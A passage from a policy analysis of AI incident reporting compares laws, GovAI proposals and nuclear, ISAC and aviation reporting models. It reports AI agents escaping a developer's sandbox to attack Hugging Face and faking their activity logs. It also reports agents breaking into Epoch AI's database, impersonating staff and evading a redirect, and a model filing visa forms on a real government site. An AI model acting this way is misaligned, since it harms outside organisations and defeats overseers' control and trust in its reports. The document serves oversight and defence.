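| Near misses | Only deception that materially increases the risk of catastrophe | The same | Outside the Act's definition |
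| Hugging Face attack | Below the threshold, according to state officials | Law not yet in force | OpenAI notified EU authorities |

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI's agents had escaped its control, but under SB 53 loss of control must be reported only if it kills or injures someone. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

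In the text that Sidhu and colleagues quote, that exclusion applies only to deception, and only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, so the deception, at least, could arguably qualify as a reportable incident. The state would still have to show that the deception had materially increased the risk of catastrophe, which would be difficult because the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

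Even if OpenAI had filed a report with California, Anthropic might not have learned anything from it. Such reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text published by CounselStack. The state can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the provision does not mention competing developers. Anthropic acted on a public statement, which no California rule had required.

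The European rules fit the attack better, because the code lists cyberattacks involving a model among the breaches that companies must report within five days. OpenAI learned of its models' role on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 25 July. A lawyer could question whether the duty covers a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was already on the market. The EU does not require an outside investigation, and developers do not have to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

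### Should the duties be broader?

In September the research organisation GovAI recommended much broader duties in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Companies would have to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data. GovAI also wants better ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would have helped Hugging Face in the days when it did not know whose agents had attacked it.

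GovAI suggests testing a safe harbour to encourage early and frank reports. Companies would also have to plan fixes, and somebody would check that they had made them and that other developers had heard the lessons. The Kemeny Commission found that the nuclear industry lacked this kind of follow-up before Three Mile Island.

A broader duty might have required OpenAI to report the takeover it discovered on 5 July. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. New York's 72-hour deadline would have made it due on 8 July, three days before the attack began. Even with a prompt report, officials could have prevented the attack only by recognising a danger that OpenAI's responders had missed and then getting the tests stopped.

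The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad reporting triggers would bury serious cases among trivial ones. This is a real concern, because a state office could do little with the tens of thousands of cases that Mills describes. But the Hugging Face attack shows that a narrow trigger can leave out serious cases. California's law is narrow mainly because it requires death, injury or catastrophe, whereas the agents damaged computer systems.

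A narrow trigger can still cover this kind of attack. For example, a law could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. That would have covered Hugging Face, Anthropic's three cases and probably the German website, but left out the failed attempts in Canada and nearly all the internal tests. GovAI would also include near misses, which would need their own severity threshold to keep the number of reports manageable.

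The FMF also argues that voluntary channels are better suited to less serious events and early warnings. OpenAI's experience gives that argument limited support. The company voluntarily told the software's developer about the flaw on 6 July, but did not publish its technical report on the agents' behaviour in May until late August. Nobody outside the FMF can tell whether its members heard anything sooner.

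### Proposals in Washington

President Trump's AI task force is working on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Its vice chair, Emil Michael, described progress at a meeting on 12 November, according to CNA, but the public statement did not say which events companies would have to report or by when. The task force also discussed how to let infrastructure companies report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences.

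The proposed ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. As ExecutiveGov describes it, the board would find the causes of major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. It could not regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. The board could therefore investigate questions that OpenAI kept out of the METR and Redwood review, such as how the company had responded to early warnings. But a majority of the board would have to vote for each investigation, and near misses might not count as major incidents. Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, introduced the bill in November with a Democratic co-sponsor, Ritchie Torres.

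U.S. Senator Mark Warner's proposed *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would let companies, researchers and others send confidential reports of safety incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The bill defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" of danger to life, health, property or the environment, which would include many near misses. Reports about the same event would share a single identifier, which would help with the counting problem. But reporting would be voluntary, and the agency would have a year after the bill became law to set up the system.

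### A warning system with China

The United States also wants to exchange warnings about AI incidents with China. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI".

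Two weeks later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something the United States would propose. The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* noted that Bessent's plan assumed Beijing would agree. By then, China had not publicly accepted the plan, and Bessent had not explained which incidents would call for a warning or how quickly it should be sent.

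In November the China-based World Internet Conference, whose contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, also called for co-ordinated incident reporting across borders. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Many governments would therefore have no established national system for learning of an incident, which they must do before they can warn another country.

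## Which of these methods would work for AI companies?

AI developers could adopt ISAC-style alerts with few changes. Nuclear-style event reports would teach them more, but developers would need to produce the reports faster and have them reviewed by people who do not work for competitors. An aviation-style reporting channel could reveal what companies omit from their own reports, but employees who use it would need protection from their employers.

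### One near miss, three designs

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to find flaws in a practice copy of a hospital's booking system. The test environment is supposed to be offline, but the agent gets online by exploiting a flaw in the program that supplies its software packages. It looks up the real hospital and opens the staff login page. A monitoring tool raises an alarm. The engineer on duty has seen dozens of false alarms that week and takes 40 minutes to stop the test. The agent has not yet tried a password, so the hospital is unharmed and never notices.

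With an ISAC-style body, the developer could send an alert the same afternoon, naming the package program, describing the flaw and suggesting a temporary fix. Other developers that use the program could apply the fix within hours. Those that use a different program would learn little, and nobody would hear about the 40 minutes. The developer would risk little, because the alert can be anonymous and the 2015 Act, while it remains in force, probably protects technical details like these.

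A nuclear-style body would also want to know why the engineer waited. On INPO's timetable for urgent events, the developer would enter a tentative record within six business days and then investigate, perhaps for months. If other developers had also been ignoring alarms, the body might recommend that every test pause automatically when an agent gets online. Reviewers would later visit each developer, watch a test and ask the person on duty what they would do about an alarm. Other companies would learn much more than they would from the alert, but the recommendation could take a year or longer. The developer would also risk more, because competitors would learn about its poor management and perhaps about its next model's abilities, and the report could help someone sue the developer.

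Under an aviation-style system, the engineer would write to an independent organisation herself. She might add that managers had told her team to keep tests running because of a launch date, a detail the company could easily leave out of its own report. The organisation would remove the names and could publish the lesson within weeks, but nobody would check whether other companies had acted on it. Unlike a pilot, an AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear her employer, so she would need protection from dismissal. Even without her name, the report might identify her, since few people would know about the 40 minutes.

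*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a similar incident from October 2026. The testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist. They tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they realised it was a copy and twice returned to the real one.

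Nobody was harmed, and both organisations published accounts voluntarily. Trajectory admitted to a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave, a detail that an ISAC alert would probably omit. Neely thinks both organisations stayed honest because each knew the other would publish. In the invented case, the hospital knows nothing, so the developer could stay silent without much risk.

### How alike are the industries?

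| | Nuclear operators | ISAC members | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 22 in INPO, more than 125 in WANO | About 5,000 in FS-ISAC | Six in the FMF agreement |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Varies by sector | Apparently strong |
| Competition | Weak among American utilities when INPO began | Often strong, but seldom over security | Intense |
| Trade secrets in a typical report | Few | Few | Possibly training methods and unreleased abilities |
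| Common designs | Several plants with each type of reactor | Shared software and suppliers | Similar methods, and many customers using the same models |
| How long lessons last | Often decades | Hours or days for many indicators | Often months |
| Regulator in the background | Inspectors at every American plant | Varies by sector | New reporting laws, but no American equivalent of the NRC |
| Insurers | Premiums partly depend on INPO's grades | Some consider ISAC membership | Most do not yet price AI risks separately |
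| Members in rival states | American and Russian operators both in WANO | FS-ISAC has members in 75 countries | No Chinese developer in the FMF |

The aviation method would work less well for AI developers, because there are so few of them that removing a developer's name would not disguise it well. Anonymity would work better for companies that use AI agents, because there are far more of them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. It also cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Such models run on other people's machines, so their developers might never see evidence of such a worm.

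AI developers seem to share a reputation, as nuclear operators do. After the break-ins of 2026, the European Union and 20 other countries called for international oversight of frontier models in general, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. But AI developers compete much harder than American utilities did when they founded INPO. As the five-firm example showed, if a company expects to gain a rival's customers after an accident, it has less reason to help prevent one.

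Outsiders are also suspicious of co-operation between AI developers. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could agree on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. A body that only shared lessons from incidents would be easier to defend, especially if smaller developers could join.

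Trade secrets are the biggest obstacle to nuclear-style inspections. An engineer from another power company can look around a plant without learning much that would help their employer win customers, but a competitor's engineer who reads an AI developer's training records might learn how to build a better model. The reviewers would therefore have to be neutral, but they would then have less recent experience of the work than INPO's reviewers do.

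Fast alerts are more valuable when many organizations rely on the same models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that three companies supply the models for over 80 percent of deployments, so one flaw could affect banks, hospitals and power companies at the same time. It also says that most developers of AI applications keep a second supplier's model ready as a backup, so a prompt warning would let them switch.

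The nuclear timetable is much too slow for AI. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. INPO took around two years to get from its first visits about damaged fuel to a binding standard. In two years, task length would double six times, making tasks 64 times as long. The reviewers would also have fewer settled standards to apply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that there is no stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly. Lessons about management should last longer. For example, a rule about who must answer an alarm could still be useful after several new models.

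Governments are starting to put more pressure on developers. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately. In November, Australia announced that it would legislate for rapid incident notification, with a regulator and significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A government review there also recommended exploring protections for people who report near misses. These plans could eventually give an AI body the kind of backing that INPO gets from the NRC. Until then, an AI company could probably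 ignore such a body's recommendations at less risk than a nuclear plant would face for ignoring INPO's.

Insurers cannot yet fill that gap. Trout and colleagues say that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to the risks of AI agents comes from policies that neither mention nor price those risks. Insurers cannot offer a discount for reducing a risk they do not charge for.

Sharing incident reports with rival states would be harder for AI companies than it was for WANO. A report on how an AI agent broke into a server might help a foreign government's hackers, whereas a report on a faulty generator gives that government little military advantage. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot in which like-minded countries would agree on common categories before working out how to exchange reports securely. This is a realistic start, but it could leave out the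 countries whose developers worry the others most.

### Dangerous reports and failures without a patch

A report about an AI model can teach people how to misuse it. If a developer publishes the exact prompt that got its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, others can try the same prompt. The developer can fix its own service, but it cannot fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Other developers need the prompt to test their models, whereas the public only needs to know what kind of failure occurred and whether the developer has fixed it.

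Aviation's searchable public database is therefore a poor model for such cases, but its confidential reports are a better one. An ISAC or a nuclear-style body could restrict the details to named staff, but thieves would have good reason to break into its files. Some AI reports are less sensitive. Trout and colleagues point out that figures on how often models invent facts, or how often safety filters fail, would not help attackers. A body could share those figures widely and restrict the methods.

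Some failures also have no patch. Closing the hole in the package program would not stop the agent from looking for another one. Jacob Krell told Infosecurity Magazine that agent failures are often "behavioral and non-deterministic". The same agent may behave differently each time, so an ISAC's software would have no fingerprint to match.

Developers could instead share a test made up of the task, instructions and tools that led to the failure. They would have to run it many times to catch rare failures. If an agent escapes in 1 percent of runs, the chance of seeing no escape in 100 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With 300 runs, that chance falls to about 5 percent. A model that passes might still escape in other circumstances, so developers would also need better barriers and alarms.

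People would still have to report what automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They also say AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. This strengthens the case for an aviation-style reporting channel, because an employee may notice a pattern that no alarm is designed to detect.

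### How *AI Security Priorities* ranked incident sharing

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among possible AI security projects. It argues that existing channels do not reliably carry reports of AI incidents between competing developers, so other companies do not hear of a failure until it happens to them. A few developers hold most of the relevant knowledge, and a lesson may be out of date within months. The paper recommends a dedicated organisation such as an AI-ISAC.

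The ranking began with five interviews, which helped researchers draw up a list of 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added to the list and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Seven other experts scored the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the efforts already under way. They then calculated:

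**Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))**

The result says less about companies sharing their failures than it appears to, because Gekker and colleagues merged three projects into one.

| Original project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Government gives AI developers intelligence about threats | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Organisations for sharing, such as an AI-ISAC | 37.89 | 0.08 |
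| Recommended protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

Government intelligence about threats took second place. The AI-ISAC project ranked seventh in importance, and that rank depends on very few people. If one of the 14 participants had changed a 4 to a 5, its average would have risen by 90 ÷ 14, or about 6.4 points. Two such changes would have lifted it above the intelligence project.

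A more serious objection is that researchers have not shown that ISAC members suffer fewer losses, although Gekker and colleagues say ISACs have "proven effective" in other sectors. Anthropic discovered its own break-ins after OpenAI published a short announcement, which is better evidence that AI developers can learn from one another. This also fits the ranking, which scores protocols as more cost-effective than a new organisation. Developers could agree on a common report format before anyone founds an AI-ISAC.

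### Insurers as collectors of incident data

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of claims, public reports and near misses. Insurers pay for losses, so they benefit when companies learn to avoid them. In the Closed Claims Project, researchers used insurers' files on anaesthesia malpractice to develop safety measures that helped sharply reduce deaths. Major cyber insurers formed a similar data-sharing partnership, CyberAcuView, in 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that AI insurers have less reason to hoard data because the data loses its value within months.

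But insurers mostly learn about events that cost money, and the agent that reached the hospital's login page would not lead to a claim. Trout and colleagues concede that developers are unlikely to volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputations. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. They want governments to require disclosure, but their specific recommendation would require it only for severe incidents and leave near misses to a voluntary, anonymous database.

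Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a larger market for AI insurance. Two of its founders made a similar case in a commentary for SC Media, suggesting that insurers could spot weaknesses that repeatedly lead to claims and press companies to fix them. That seems a more realistic role for insurers than finding near misses.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) goes further and proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, possibly through a mutual insurer owned by the developers. The developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies lend staff to INPO. The insurer would stand to lose so much that it would have to study the risks before accidents happened. The nuclear precedent is encouraging, because the mutual insurer NEIL helps keep companies in INPO. But NEIL can spread a loss across many plants, whereas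 an AI mutual might have only a handful of members. A catastrophe at one member could ruin the insurer, though that risk would also lead members to watch each other closely.

### Outside audits

An auditor could find a near miss that a company had not reported. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors access to non-public records, staff and the inner workings of models. Auditors would review the company regularly and return after events such as serious incidents. They could see especially sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. In the invented case, they might compare the time of the alarm with the time the test stopped and ask about the 40-minute gap. The regular reviews would matter most here, because a company might not consider a harmless escape serious enough to call the auditors back.

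The main weakness is that the company usually pays the auditor and can influence what the audit covers, much as OpenAI limited the outside review of the Hugging Face attack. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and creating a body to oversee the auditors.

Even a well-run audit could miss problems. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, audits would probably catch careless companies more often than dishonest ones.

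### The choices a founder must make

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. Its framework includes the questions of who submits and receives reports, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is submitted. Anyone founding an incident-reporting body for AI would have to settle these questions and several others.

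AI companies should report their models' own failures as well as outside attacks, so INPO is a better precedent than most ISACs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal by Ortega that developers decide in advance which events to report. A good starting rule would require them to report any unauthorised access to an outside system, and any attempt at it that only the last safeguard stopped, even in training or internal tests.

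NASA is the best precedent for who should hold the reports, because it cannot punish the people who write to it. E-ISAC shows how hard it is to win trust when the same organisation also enforces rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise recommends separating operators, regulators and investigators, so that companies cannot suppress reports and regulators cannot politicise them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), it would set benchmarks for the companies' safety promises and might test models itself. A developer could hesitate to report a failure to the organisation that judges it, so a different organisation should hold the confidential reports.

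Employees who report incidents need anonymity, as pilots do, but it suits AI developers less well. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) suggests that developers disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party. But six developers would be hard to keep anonymous, and reviewers need to know which one to visit. INPO's practice of letting members see one another's results suits such a small group better. The many companies that use AI agents but don't develop them could stay anonymous, as FS-ISAC's members can.

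WANO makes reporting a duty of membership and looks into reactors that report nothing. An AI body could do the same for developers and share its detailed reports only with those that contribute. It should still send urgent warnings to everyone, since a small company that has nothing to share can run the same flawed software.

INPO is the obvious model for follow-up, but visits every two years would be too infrequent for AI companies. An AI body could ask developers to prove within weeks that they had run a shared test or changed their alarms. Neutral auditors could then check a sample of this proof while protecting trade secrets.

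Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, shows the danger of having no sanctions. Expelling a developer would be a poor first step, because the body would no longer see that developer's tests. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. A deposit could work before insurers or regulators are ready to help, provided it is large enough to matter to very rich companies. After that, the body could follow INPO's example and write to the company's directors, and then to the regulator if that fails.

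The best precedent for publication is the governments' nuclear reporting system, which keeps reports confidential but publishes summaries. An AI body should publish its lessons much more often than every three years, once developers have had time to protect their systems, and leave out prompts or methods that would help someone repeat the failure. It should also publish how many reports each member files and how many recommendations each has carried out, so outsiders can see whether members keep their promises.
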